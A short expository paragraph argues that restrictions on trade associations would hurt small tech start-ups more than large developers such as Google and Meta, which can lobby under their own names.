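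Small companies have the most to lose from restrictions on trade associations. Without an association, a ten-person start-up may learn about a bill only after it passes, while Google and Meta can afford their own lobbyists. Large developers often dominate the associations, so a small member's dues may pay for someone else's argument. But if new rules made associations too costly or risky to join, the big companies would go on lobbying under their own names and the start-ups would mostly go unheard.
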